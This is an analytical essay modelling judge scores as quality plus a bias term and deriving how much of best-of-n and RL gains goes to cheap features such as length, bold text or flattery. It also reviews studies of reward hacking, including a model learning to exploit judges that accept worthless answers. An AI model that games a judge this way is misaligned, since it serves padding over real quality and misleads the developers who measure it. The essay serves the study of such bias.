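# How a small judge bias comes to dominate selection when the biased feature is cheap to vary

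## What does it mean for a judge's score to be quality plus a small bias?

A language model can write many answers to the same prompt, and its developers need a way to tell which are better. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Many judges are reward models, which developers train on human preferences between pairs of answers to output one number per answer. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using a prompted judge either to score a single answer or to pick the better of two.

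The simplest use of a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n answers from a fixed model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way with n = 64. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's.

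Selection and training both reward a higher score, whether it comes from a better answer or from something else, such as length, bold text or flattery. A bias towards such a feature can be small enough to barely change the judge's rankings, but that doesn't determine how much of the gain from selection or training is due to the bias. Working that out requires a model of the score.

### The score as a sum

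Take a judge that grades answers from 1 to 10 and adds a little for each extra word. Its score is

S = Q + bF.

The judge reports a score S = Q + bF. Q is the quality that the score should measure, in the judge's own points. F is the biased feature, here the number of words, and b is the bias weight, the points the judge adds per unit of F. If b is 0.002 points per word, a hundred extra words add 0.2 points. A 300-word answer worth 6 points then scores 6.6, and it beats a better 100-word answer worth 6.3 points, which scores only 6.5.

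Real judges also make mistakes unrelated to length. A third term, ε, can represent this noise: S = Q + bF + ε. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes judgment bias, a systematic response to features irrelevant to the task, from judgment error, a failure to estimate quality because the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. For example, a judge makes an error when it overlooks a false step in a proof and shows bias when it prefers a padded version of a sound proof.

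Other researchers model scores in much the same way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and in their controlled bias-injection experiments they add a fixed bonus for a yes-or-no feature. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, multiply a human preference score by a constant, which converts it into the judge's points, and add a weighted sum of features. Their version also shows that b depends on the choice of Q. If Q is human preference, and people like somewhat longer answers, then b measures only how much more the judge favors length than people do.

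### Measuring the bias weight with edited pairs

We can estimate b by comparing the scores of two answers that differ only in the feature. Their quality is the same, so the score gap is b times the difference in F. If adding 150 words raises the score by 0.3 points on average, b is 0.002 points per word. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of long and short answers fails. Long answers may differ from short ones in other ways, and the comparison attributes the effects of all those differences to length.

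Language models can produce such pairs by rewriting, but imperfectly. When told to change one attribute and nothing else, GPT-4o also corrected typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites have the typos corrected, so the corrections cancel out. To check this, they planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel. An initial vowel should have no effect on the score. With the double rewrite, its estimated effect stayed near zero however many typos they planted, while with the plain comparison and the single rewrite it moved further from zero. On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's stray changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect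 on the score simply adds to the feature's effect.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the double rewrite to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they used GPT-4o to write and rewrite answers to 100 queries, then gave the pairs to four reward models and three prompted judges. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the reference.

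The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The prompted judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people split about evenly. But the reward models' strong preference for lists (89.5%) was close to the human one. Across all features, the models' verdicts contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

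With only a hundred pairs, a single judge's win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The authors themselves supplied the human verdicts on vagueness. The edits did not always isolate the intended feature. For example, the sample verbose answer about exercise adds particulars that the short answer lacks, such as 30 minutes of jogging a day. The instruction printed in the appendix for undoing list structure is to remove agreeable language, which is either a misprint or a flaw in that one comparison.

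These percentages count wins, while b is in points. If the edits changed only length and there were no noise, a judge would prefer the longer version every time, whether b was 0.002 or 2. The observed rate is below 100% because the rewriting also changes quality and because judges are noisy. If the score gaps follow a normal distribution, a 60.1% win rate means that the average gap is about a quarter of the gaps' standard deviation, but its size in points is still unknown. b can be positive even when the win rate is below one half. The jargon-laden versions lost slightly more often than they won, but people liked them far less, which suggests that the rewriting lowered Q and that the judges' bonus made up part of the loss. *DynaCF* (2026) records both the change in the score margin after an edit and whether the preference flips. Only the signed change in margin, divided by the size of the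 edit, estimates b.

The bias b can be negative, so its sign matters. Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct answers to school mathematics problems in a concise form (171 words on average) and a verbose form (477 words), each against an incorrect answer. An older model scored the verbose answers higher, but several newer ones scored them lower, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to discourage length. Maia Polo and colleagues compared six prompted judges with human raters and found that all six scored longer answers lower than people did and favoured bold text more. *Play Favorites* (2025) regressed judges' scores on reference scores and found a positive association with length. These last two studies analysed existing answers rather than edited pairs, so neither isolates the effect of length.

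### When is a bias small?

The effect of a small weight, such as 0.002 points per word, depends on how much the answers vary in length. If every answer to a prompt is about 200 words, give or take five, the bonus is nearly the same for all of them and hardly affects the choice. If the answers range from 100 words to 1,500, the bonus alone can separate two of them by 2.8 points.

The useful yardstick is the spread, the standard deviation of a quantity among answers to the same prompt. With σ_F for the spread of the feature and σ_Q for the spread of quality, the bias ratio is

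r = bσ_F / σ_Q.

The ratio r is the typical difference in bonus divided by the typical difference in quality. It has no units, so it stays the same if the judge grades out of 100 instead of 10. If quality has a spread of 1 point and b is fixed, r is 0.1 when length has a spread of 50 words, 0.3 at 150 words and 1 at 500 words. The ratio also rises when the answers are closer in quality. On an easy prompt where σ_Q is only 0.2 points, a length spread of 100 words is enough for r = 1.

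Fein and colleagues found that the within-prompt correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across their five models. If length were independent of quality and the judges had no noise, the absolute value of r would be about 0.1. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and estimating r for a particular judge takes more care.

The usual test of a judge is its accuracy, meaning how often it puts two answers in the right order. Suppose that Q and F are independent and normally distributed, and leave out noise for the moment. Draw two answers to the same prompt. Let u be the gap in quality between them and v the gap in the feature, each divided by its own standard deviation. The score gap then has the same sign as u + rv, and the judge misorders the pair when u and u + rv have opposite signs. On a plane with axes u and v, the points where this happens fill two opposite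 wedges between the lines u = 0 and u + rv = 0, and each wedge has an angle of arctan(r). Since the distribution of (u, v) is the same in every direction, the wedges contain a fraction 2 arctan(r) / 2π of all pairs:

share of pairs misordered = arctan(r) / π.

If the noise is also normal and independent, including it changes the formula to arctan(√(r² + ν²)) / π, where ν is the spread of the noise divided by σ_Q. The table applies this formula to the word-counting judge with σ_Q = 1 point.

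| Spread of length | r | Misordered, no noise | Misordered, noise as large as quality (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 0 | 0% | 25.0% |
| 50 words | 0.1 | 3.2% | 25.1% |
| 150 words | 0.3 | 9.3% | 25.7% |
| 500 words | 1 | 25.0% | 30.4% |

A ratio of 0.3 lowers accuracy by nine points when the judge is noiseless but by less than one point when it is noisy, a drop an evaluator would struggle to detect.

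The choice of test pairs can also hide the bias. At r = 0.3 without noise, the judge misorders fewer than 1% of pairs whose quality differs by one σ_Q, but about 32% of pairs that differ by a fifth of σ_Q. A benchmark that compares clearly good answers with clearly bad ones will therefore reveal very little of the bias.

Benchmark results mostly fit this picture. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together. The models then preferred the longer answer in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1%, and their preference for jargon roughly halved, while their average score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, fell by about 0.9%. Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from their models' internal activations, which cut the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1%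 to 69.3%. But correcting a bias sometimes improves accuracy. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted an estimated length term from the scores of 33 reward models and gained 3.11 points on RewardBench on average, with larger improvements for the more strongly biased models.

### Three meanings of "dominates"

Selection and training raise the mean score. The selected advantage is the mean score of the selected or trained answers minus the mean score of the original model's answers. In the additive model, it equals the rise in mean quality plus b times the rise in the mean of the feature, plus a noise term if the judge is noisy.

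The bias share is the fraction of the selected advantage that comes from the feature. Suppose selection raises the word-counting judge's mean score by 2 points and the mean length by 300 words. The extra words account for 0.6 points, so the bias share is 30%.

The marginal bias share is the same fraction for the next small increase in score, whether that increase comes from more samples or more training. It can differ greatly from the overall share. If the next 0.1 points consist of 0.08 from words and 0.02 from quality, the marginal share is 80%, although the overall share has only risen from 30% to about 32%. A developer needs the overall share to judge whether the finished product is mostly padding, but the marginal share is the better guide to whether to continue. Wang and colleagues use the term reward hacking only for the stage at which the bias term rises while true reward stays flat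 or falls. In a noiseless additive model with a rising score, this means a marginal bias share of at least 100%, which is a stricter condition than exceeding 50%.

For a yes-or-no feature, we can also measure prevalence, the fraction of selected answers that have the feature. Readers notice prevalence, and it can be high even when the bias share is low. Suppose that half of a model's answers contain a bold heading, that the judge adds 0.5 points for one, and that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point and independent of headings. Among the top 1% of answers by score, about 80% have the heading. Yet the heading accounts for only about 5% of the selected advantage, because most of what lifts an answer into the top 1% is quality. The two measures can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the bias dominates. Wang and colleagues track a form of prevalence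 among high-scoring outputs together with the gap between biased and clean scores, which avoids relying on either alone.

### What the sum leaves out

The additive model gives the judge one weight for one feature on every prompt. Judges usually have several biases, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, answer position and redundant whitespace among the known ones besides length. The model can include a term of the form bF for each, but the features may be correlated, and editing one may change another. Length can also contribute to quality. The same paper cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. On those prompts, some of the extra words add to quality and should be counted in Q.

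Features can also interact, so that the bonus for one depends on another or on quality. A judge might reward a confident tone only in answers that already look competent, in which case no single b describes the bonus for tone. Sycophancy seems to be a hard case of this kind. When Fein and colleagues used a simple linear correction to reduce their reward models' agreement with mistaken users, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or made something else worse. For sycophancy, Q and bF may not be separate inside the judge.

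Bonuses also level off. A judge may score a 300-word answer higher than a 100-word one but give no extra credit for going from 800 words to 1,000, and a judge that grades out of 10 can't raise a score that is already 10. Huang and colleagues allow for the levelling off with length by replacing bF with a smooth curve, which they estimate from the scores of answers of similar length. The bias weight is then the slope of the curve at the lengths the model currently produces, and it can shrink towards zero as selection or training makes answers longer. A yes-or-no feature has a hard limit, because once every answer has the bold heading, the heading can't add any more points.

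## How does best-of-n split its gain between quality and the biased feature?

Suppose that quality and the biased feature are independent and normally distributed across a model's answers to one prompt and, for now, that the judge has no noise. The bias share of best-of-n then has an exact formula that doesn't depend on n. Real answers won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the result is a useful baseline because if the share grows with n, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

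### How far above average the winner scores

The score S = Q + bF is the sum of two independent normal quantities, so it is normal too, and its variance is the sum of their variances:

σ_S² = σ_Q² + b²σ_F² = σ_Q²(1 + r²).

When quality has a spread of 1 point and length has a spread of 150 words (r = 0.3), the word-counting judge's scores have a spread of √1.09, or about 1.04 points.

On average, the winner's score lies m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). There is no exact formula for m(n) (Gwern, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*), so people look it up or compute it numerically. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.54 for n = 10. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest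 and lowest of 100 draws. By symmetry, this gap is twice m(100), so m(100) is 2.51. For large n, m(n) is close to (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4 (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*), which gives 3.24 for n = 1,000.

m(n) keeps growing as n increases, but its growth slows quickly. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

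### Splitting the winner's score

Best-of-n uses nothing about an answer except its score. A winner that scored 8.2 is therefore, on average, no different from any other answer that scored 8.2, and we only need to know how good answers with a given score tend to be. With normal distributions, mean quality is a straight-line function of the score:

E[Q | S = s] = μ_Q + β(s − μ_S), where β = Cov(Q, S) / σ_S².

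Here μ_Q and μ_S are the means of quality and score. The line is straight because the remainder Q − βS is independent of S. Its covariance with S is Cov(Q, S) − βσ_S², which is zero by the choice of β, and for jointly normal quantities zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore has the same mean at every score, so selecting on S can change Q only through the term βS.

The winner's score is m(n)σ_S above the mean. Multiplying by β gives the rise in mean quality, and the same argument works for the bonus bF:

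rise in quality = m(n) · Cov(Q, S) / σ_S

rise in bonus = m(n) · Cov(bF, S) / σ_S

Because Q and F are independent, Cov(Q, S) is just σ_Q², and Cov(bF, S) is b²σ_F², which equals r²σ_Q². Substituting σ_S = σ_Q√(1 + r²) gives

rise in quality = m(n)σ_Q / √(1 + r²)

rise in bonus = m(n)σ_Q r² / √(1 + r²).

The two rises add up to m(n)σ_S, the whole selected advantage. Dividing the second by the total gives

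bias share = r² / (1 + r²).

The factor m(n) cancels. An unbiased judge, whose score is Q alone, would raise quality by m(n)σ_Q. The biased judge achieves only a fraction 1/√(1 + r²) of that gain, which equals the correlation between quality and its score.

| r | Pairs misordered | Bias share | Quality gain kept | Samples an unbiased judge needs to match best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 8% | 96% | about 75 |
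| 1 | 25% | 50% | 71% | about 16 |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 32% | fewer than 3 |

The fraction of quality lost is smaller than the bias share. At r = 1, half of the selected advantage is bonus, yet the winner still has 71% of the quality gain that an unbiased judge would have delivered. The biased judge's scores have a larger spread, which makes the selected advantage larger, so part of the bonus comes on top of the quality gain instead of replacing it. With the word-counting judge and n = 100, the winner scores 2.62 points above average, with 2.40 from quality and 0.22 from 108 extra words. An unbiased judge would have gained 2.51 points of quality, so the bias reduces the quality gain by about a tenth of a point.

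At r = 3, the answer a biased judge picks from 1,000 is only about 1.03σ_Q better than average. An unbiased judge would achieve the same gain by choosing from four.

### Adding noise

If the judge also makes independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation νσ_Q, the same steps show that the selected advantage splits between quality, bonus and noise in the proportions 1 : r² : ν². For r = 0.3 and ν = 1, quality and noise each account for 48% of the advantage and the bonus accounts for 4%.

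The bias share is half what it was with the noiseless judge, but the judge is just as biased. Noise lowers the quality gain and the bonus gain by the same factor, so selection still adds r² = 0.09 points of bonus for every point of quality. The ratio of bonus gain to quality gain is therefore a better way to compare judges with different amounts of noise than the bonus's share of the whole selected advantage.

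There is also a neat link to accuracy. The share of pairs that the judge misorders is arctan(√(r² + ν²))/π, and quality's share of the advantage is 1/(1 + r² + ν²). Eliminating r and ν leaves

quality's share = cos²(π × share of pairs misordered).

If a judge orders 90% of same-prompt pairs correctly, quality accounts for 90% of the selected answers' advantage. At 70% accuracy, quality accounts for only about 35%. In this model, then, the judge's accuracy on the sampled model's own answers determines how much of the gain is real, but not whether the rest comes from noise or bias. Noise has no consistent effect on the selected answers, whereas a bias pushes them all the same way, so a reader who sees many of them will notice the padding.

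### Why the feature's spread counts as much as the bias weight

The ratio of bonus gain to quality gain is r² = b²σ_F²/σ_Q². Doubling either the bias weight b or the feature's spread σ_F quadruples this ratio.

The squares arise because doubling either b or σ_F has two effects. Both changes make length matter more in deciding which answer wins, so winners are longer. Doubling b also doubles the points the judge adds for each extra word, while doubling σ_F means that longer answers exceed the average by more words. Starting from r = 0.3, one doubling of either quantity raises the bias share from 8% to 26%, and another raises it to 59%. If the judge's weight stayed at 0.002 points per word and the spread of length rose from 150 words to 600, the judge would therefore go from mostly rewarding quality to mostly rewarding length. Halving the spread of quality has the same effect on the share as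 doubling the spread of length.

The two routes do produce winners of different lengths. At n = 100, doubling b raises the average winner's extra length from 108 words to about 194. Doubling the spread of length raises it to about 387, because each word still adds only 0.002 points, so matching the bonus from doubling b takes twice as many words.

A developer who tests only the judge can miss part of the problem, because the judge determines only the weight b. Both σ_F and σ_Q depend on the model that writes the answers, the prompt and the sampling settings, so the same judge can be harmless with one model and mostly reward padding with another.

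### Why more samples leave the share unchanged

For the word-counting judge with r = 0.3, the gains at three sample counts are:

| n | Rise in quality (points) | Rise in bonus (points) | Extra words | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.13 | 66 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.22 | 108 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.10 | 0.28 | 140 | 8.3% |

Each additional sample increases m(n), which raises quality and bonus in the same proportion. The marginal bias share therefore equals the overall share at every n, so drawing more samples can't change whether quality or the biased feature contributes more to the gain. With two or more samples, the feature accounts for more than half of the gain if r is above 1 and less than half if r is below 1.

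Winners get longer as n rises, by 66 words at n = 10 and 140 at n = 1,000. This happens even when length's share of the gain is constant, so a developer can't tell from length alone whether the bias is taking over. They would also need to plot quality against n, measured by something other than the biased judge.

How often the judge picks the truly best answer can also mislead. Gwern discusses the probability that the top item on one of two correlated normal variables is also the top item on the other. Unless the correlation is perfect, this probability falls towards zero as n grows. In his simulations, the correlation has to be about 0.78 for an even chance of agreement among 10 items and about 0.91 among 100. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to r of about 0.46. A judge with that ratio and no noise picks the best of 100 answers only half the time, yet it keeps 91% of the achievable quality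 gain because the answers it picks instead are usually nearly as good.

### The same formula in breeding and in Goodhart's law

Animal breeders work with the same formula. They choose parents by a trait they can measure, such as body weight, but an animal's weight depends partly on its genes and partly on its feed and surroundings. The breeder's equation is

R = h²D.

D is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, the fraction of the trait's variance due to additive genetic effects. If h² is 0.4 and the parents are 10 kg heavier than average, the offspring should be about 4 kg heavier. In the judge's case, quality corresponds to the heritable part of the trait and the bonus to the part due to environment, so h² becomes 1/(1 + r²). Breeders also write D as a selection intensity times the trait's standard deviation,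 and m(n) is the intensity for keeping one candidate out of n.

In breeders' formula for correlated response, a trait that nobody selected for shifts in proportion to its genetic covariance with the selected trait, much as length rises here because it covaries with the score. The two cases differ after selection. The effects of good feed don't pass to the next generation, so the breeder loses only part of the expected gain, whereas the extra words stay in the selected answer.

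AI researchers usually call this effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The regressional one occurs when selection on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the paper's simple model, M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and the noise is normally distributed. High values of M tend to come with both high values of G and large errors, so G falls short of M by a predictable amount. A biased judge fits this description, with bF as the error.

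Manheim and Garrabrant select every case above a threshold instead of the best of n, but the split is the same. In the normal model, mean quality rises with score along a straight line, so any rule based only on the score gives the same bias share, whether it keeps the top answer, the top 5% or everything above 8 points. The rules differ only in how far they raise the mean score.

They describe the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because the goal still improves as selection becomes stricter, even though the proxy overstates the gain. They also mention the name "tails come apart", which is close to the title of a 2014 essay by Thrasymachus that appears in Gwern's *‘order statistics’ directory*.

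Wen, Lou and colleagues apply the formula to reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They use the straight-line relation from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 paper on overoptimization, in which the true reward and the error are independent and normal. They define the "degree of overoptimization" as the expected true reward divided by the expected score, which equals σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ²), where σ is the spread of the error. If the bonus is the only error, this is 1/(1 + r²), or one minus the bias share. They relate this ratio to accuracy through an integral they solve numerically, and the cosine formula above gives the same curve in closed form.

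### Where the formula fails

The derivation used normality to make mean quality a straight-line function of the score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an identity that holds for any continuous score distribution and shows what happens when the line bends. Let q(u) be the mean quality of answers at score quantile u, so that q(0.99) is the mean quality at the 99th percentile of scores. All n answers fall below quantile u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and

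mean quality of the winner = ∫ q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1.

This standard identity also applies to the bonus, with a second curve that gives the mean bonus at each quantile. In the normal model, both curves, measured from their means, are multiples of the normal quantile function, so the ratio of their integrals is the same at every n. For any other distribution, the share stays constant at every n only if the two curves are still proportional, which again requires mean quality to be a linear function of the score.

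Normality is sufficient for the split to stay constant as n changes, but it isn't necessary. If Q and bF are independent and have the same distribution, of any shape, they contribute equally on average at any given score, so each accounts for half of the gain at every n. In most other non-normal cases, the ratio of their average contributions varies with the score, so the split changes with n.

The bold heading is worth 0.5 points and appears in half of the answers. Coded as 0 or 1, it has a standard deviation of 0.5, so with a quality spread of 1 point, r is 0.25 and the formula gives a bias share of 5.9%. At n = 100, the formula predicts a bonus gain of 0.15 points, close to the true figure of about 0.14. At n = 1,000,000, it predicts 0.30 points, which is impossible because the average bonus would rise by only 0.25 even if every winner had the heading. The true gain is about 0.21 points,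 and the bias share has fallen to about 4%. For this feature, the normal formula works well at ordinary values of n but overstates the bias at extreme ones.

Departures from normality can also increase the feature's share of the gain. For instance, the share rises with n if quality has a ceiling and the bonus doesn't. Gui and colleagues show that with bounded quality and independent normal errors, the winner's mean quality never falls as n grows, but with sufficiently heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average quality without selection.

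These departures are hard to detect in advance because best-of-n selects from a small part of the distribution. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. The standard deviations in r come mostly from ordinary answers, and a distribution can look normal in the middle but quite different in the top 1%. An estimate of r from a few dozen answers per prompt is therefore reasonable for predicting best-of-10 but riskier for best-of-1,000.

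Coarse scores also limit the gain from best-of-n, because they create ties. Stretching or compressing the judge's scale doesn't change which answer wins, since best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores. But if the judge rounds to whole points out of 10 and gives 5% of answers a 10, a sample of 100 will usually contain several 10s. Breaking the tie at random picks a random answer from that 5%, so drawing more samples barely helps.

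### How well the model fits reward models

Wen and colleagues tested the normal model using reward models as both the proxy and the true standard. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, flipping a different fraction of the preference labels for each, and used each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. For each of 2,733 prompts, they drew 1,280 answers. They then measured how much of the achievable gain in the standard's score selecting with each proxy achieved, which is the quantity called "quality gain kept" in the table above.

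If the normal model held exactly, accuracy on the sampled model's answers would determine the gain kept, and the rank correlation between accuracy and gain kept would be 1 apart from sampling error. When the researchers measured accuracy on the standard benchmark answers, the correlation was 0.75. Those answers come from other models, which could explain part of the shortfall, but when the researchers used answers from the model they were sampling, the correlation was 0.64. The comparison is imperfect because they averaged over prompts, and r may differ a great deal between prompts.

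A second check is whether the fraction of the gain kept stays the same when the two scores swap roles. For one prompt and two jointly normal scores it should, because the fraction equals their correlation. The measured fractions showed no obvious symmetry.

The results also depended on which model served as the standard. When it was trained on unflipped labels, the true score hardly fell as selection became stronger, as the formula predicts. When it was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the true score fell for nearly all proxies, which can't happen in the normal model with independent errors. Wen and colleagues suspect other Goodhart effects, such as the extremal kind, in which the relation between proxy and goal is different at extreme scores.

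The errors in their proxies came from flipped labels, not a known bias towards one feature, so the experiment tests the normality and independence assumptions but does not measure a bias share. It suggests the formula is a reasonable first estimate for some judges and wrong for others with similar accuracy.

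## What makes a feature cheap to vary, and why does independence from quality matter?

In best-of-n, the ratio of bonus gain to quality gain is b²σ_F²/σ_Q², so a feature's spread (σ_F) matters as much as the weight the judge gives it (b). Calling length or bold text "cheap" to vary can mean that it has a wide spread, that training hardly has to change the model to get more of it, or that producing more of it takes little effort. With normal distributions and quadratic penalties, all three meanings give the same split between quality and bonus.

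### Spread as the inverse of price

Suppose a developer wants an answer at least 300 words longer than average, and answer lengths are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 50 words, only about one answer in a billion is long enough. At 150 words it is about one in 44, and at 600 words almost one in three. The developer therefore needs fewer samples when length varies more.

Training can make long answers common, but the KL penalty puts a price on the change. KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable training has made them. If the feature is normal with spread σ_F, and training raises its mean by d and leaves its spread alone, then

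KL = d² / (2σ_F²).

This follows from the logarithm of the new density divided by the old one at a value x, which equals [2d(x − μ_F) − d²] / (2σ_F²), where μ_F is the old mean. After training, x − μ_F averages d, so the expression averages d²/(2σ_F²). This is the smallest KL divergence from the old distribution that can raise the mean by d, because any distribution with the new mean has a KL divergence equal to this amount plus its divergence from the shifted normal, which can't be negative.

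The 300 extra words therefore require a KL divergence of 2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) if the spread is 150 words, 0.125 nats if it is 600 words, and 18 nats if it is 50 words. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts this bound at about 4.5 nats for n = 256, which can move a normally distributed feature by at most three of its standard deviations.

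Quality has a price of the same form. Let training raise mean quality by x points and the mean of the feature by y units, and let λ be the weight on the KL penalty. If Q and F are independent, their costs add, and training maximises

x + by − λ[x² / (2σ_Q²) + y² / (2σ_F²)].

The best choice is x = σ_Q²/λ and y = bσ_F²/λ. Quality then adds σ_Q²/λ to the score, and the feature adds b²σ_F²/λ. The ratio of these gains is r², the same as in best-of-n. A weaker penalty raises both gains by the same factor.

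The judge that adds 0.002 points per word gives a one-point bonus for 500 extra words. If length has a spread of 150 words, gaining that bonus takes 5.6 nats, while gaining a point of quality takes 0.5 nats if quality has a spread of 1 point. If length has a spread of 600 words, the bonus takes only 0.35 nats, less than the point of quality.

For a yes-or-no feature, raising the fraction of answers that have it from p to q costs at least

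q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Getting the feature into every answer requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the current model, where p is the share of answers that already have the feature. A bold heading that half of the answers already have requires 0.69 nats, and one that appears in one answer in 10,000 requires 9.2. The heading is only a few characters long in either case, so the divergence depends more on how often the model already produces the feature than on how hard the feature is to write. Difficulty can still matter, and Wang and colleagues, who injected biases into a judge, separately measured how reliably their model could produce each feature on request.

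*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives evidence that a model's existing habits affect which of a judge's errors it learns to exploit. The researchers trained a small model against judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket, as correct. For each pattern of worthless answer, they multiplied the starting model's rate of producing it by the judge's rate of accepting it. The pattern with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only 6. The researchers had planted the patterns in the starting model at different rates because it hardly ever produced them by itself, and no exploitation appeared in control runs without planting.

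*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also measures distance in spreads, in order to detect answers that exploit a reward model. It represents each answer as a point inside the reward model and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the original model's answers, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much those answers vary in it. (For two normal distributions with the same spreads and correlations, the KL divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means.) Answers that exploited the reward model lay unusually far out, so the method penalises this distance during training. A change of a given size adds less to the penalty if the feature already varied widely in the original model's answers, as features that are cheap to vary do.

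### A model of effort

We can also write the costs down directly, without reference to samples. Suppose that an optimizer, meaning any procedure that raises the score, pays c_Q x²/2 to raise quality by x points and c_F y²/2 to raise the feature by y units. It maximises

x + by − c_Q x²/2 − c_F y²/2

and so chooses x = 1/c_Q and y = b/c_F. Each unit of the feature adds b points, so the score gains from quality and the feature stand as

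1 to b²c_Q/c_F.

The KL penalty is the special case in which c_Q = λ/σ_Q² and c_F = λ/σ_F². Substituting these turns b²c_Q/c_F into r².

The table uses a bias weight of 0.1, so one unit of the feature raises the judge's score a tenth as much as one point of quality does.

| How many times cheaper the feature is (c_Q/c_F) | Units of feature per point of quality | Bias share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
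| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

When the feature is a hundred times cheaper to vary than quality, the optimizer adds ten units of it for every point of quality. Each unit raises the judge's score by 0.1 points, so the ten units add one point, which is half of the total gain. The hundredfold difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in standard deviation.

Whether a feature is "a hundred times cheaper" to vary than quality depends on the units. If we count length in hundreds of words instead of words, the bias weight b becomes 100 times larger and the cost c_F becomes 10,000 times larger, but b²/c_F stays the same. Comparing the costs of varying a feature and varying quality therefore means little without the bias weight in the same units.

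b is squared because the costs are quadratic, so each additional unit costs more than the last. If the cost per unit were constant for both quality and the feature, an optimizer with a fixed budget would spend all of it on whichever gave more points per unit of cost. A feature with b = 0.1 would then account for the whole gain once a unit of it cost less than a tenth as much as a unit of quality.

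### The multitask model in economics

Economists developed this model for employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays an agent for several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, bears the cost of that effort, and receives pay that is linear in measured performance. In the simplest case, where each measure equals effort plus noise, the agent works on each task until the pay for one more unit of effort equals its marginal cost. If effort on one task doesn't affect the cost of another, raising a task's pay rate increases effort on it in inverse proportion to the slope of its marginal cost. A biased judge is like a pay scheme with a rate of 1 for quality and b for the feature.

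Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect curiosity and writing to drill the tested skills. In a footnote, they mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating. Giving out answers is closer to a biased feature, because it raises scores without teaching the students anything. Their model allows for such manipulation, and they explain in another footnote that a measure the agent can manipulate may create the same incentive problem as a noisy one.

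In both the employment model and the judge setting, effort rises until the reward equals the marginal cost, and it is lower when that cost rises more steeply. But the model's agent dislikes risk, which makes incentives based on noisy measures expensive for the employer. This problem doesn't arise in training that maximises the average score. Earlier work in which the agent adjusts effort continuously over time justifies the model's linear pay, whereas S = Q + bF is just an assumption about the judge. The bias b is also usually unintended, unlike the pay rates, which the employer sets on purpose.

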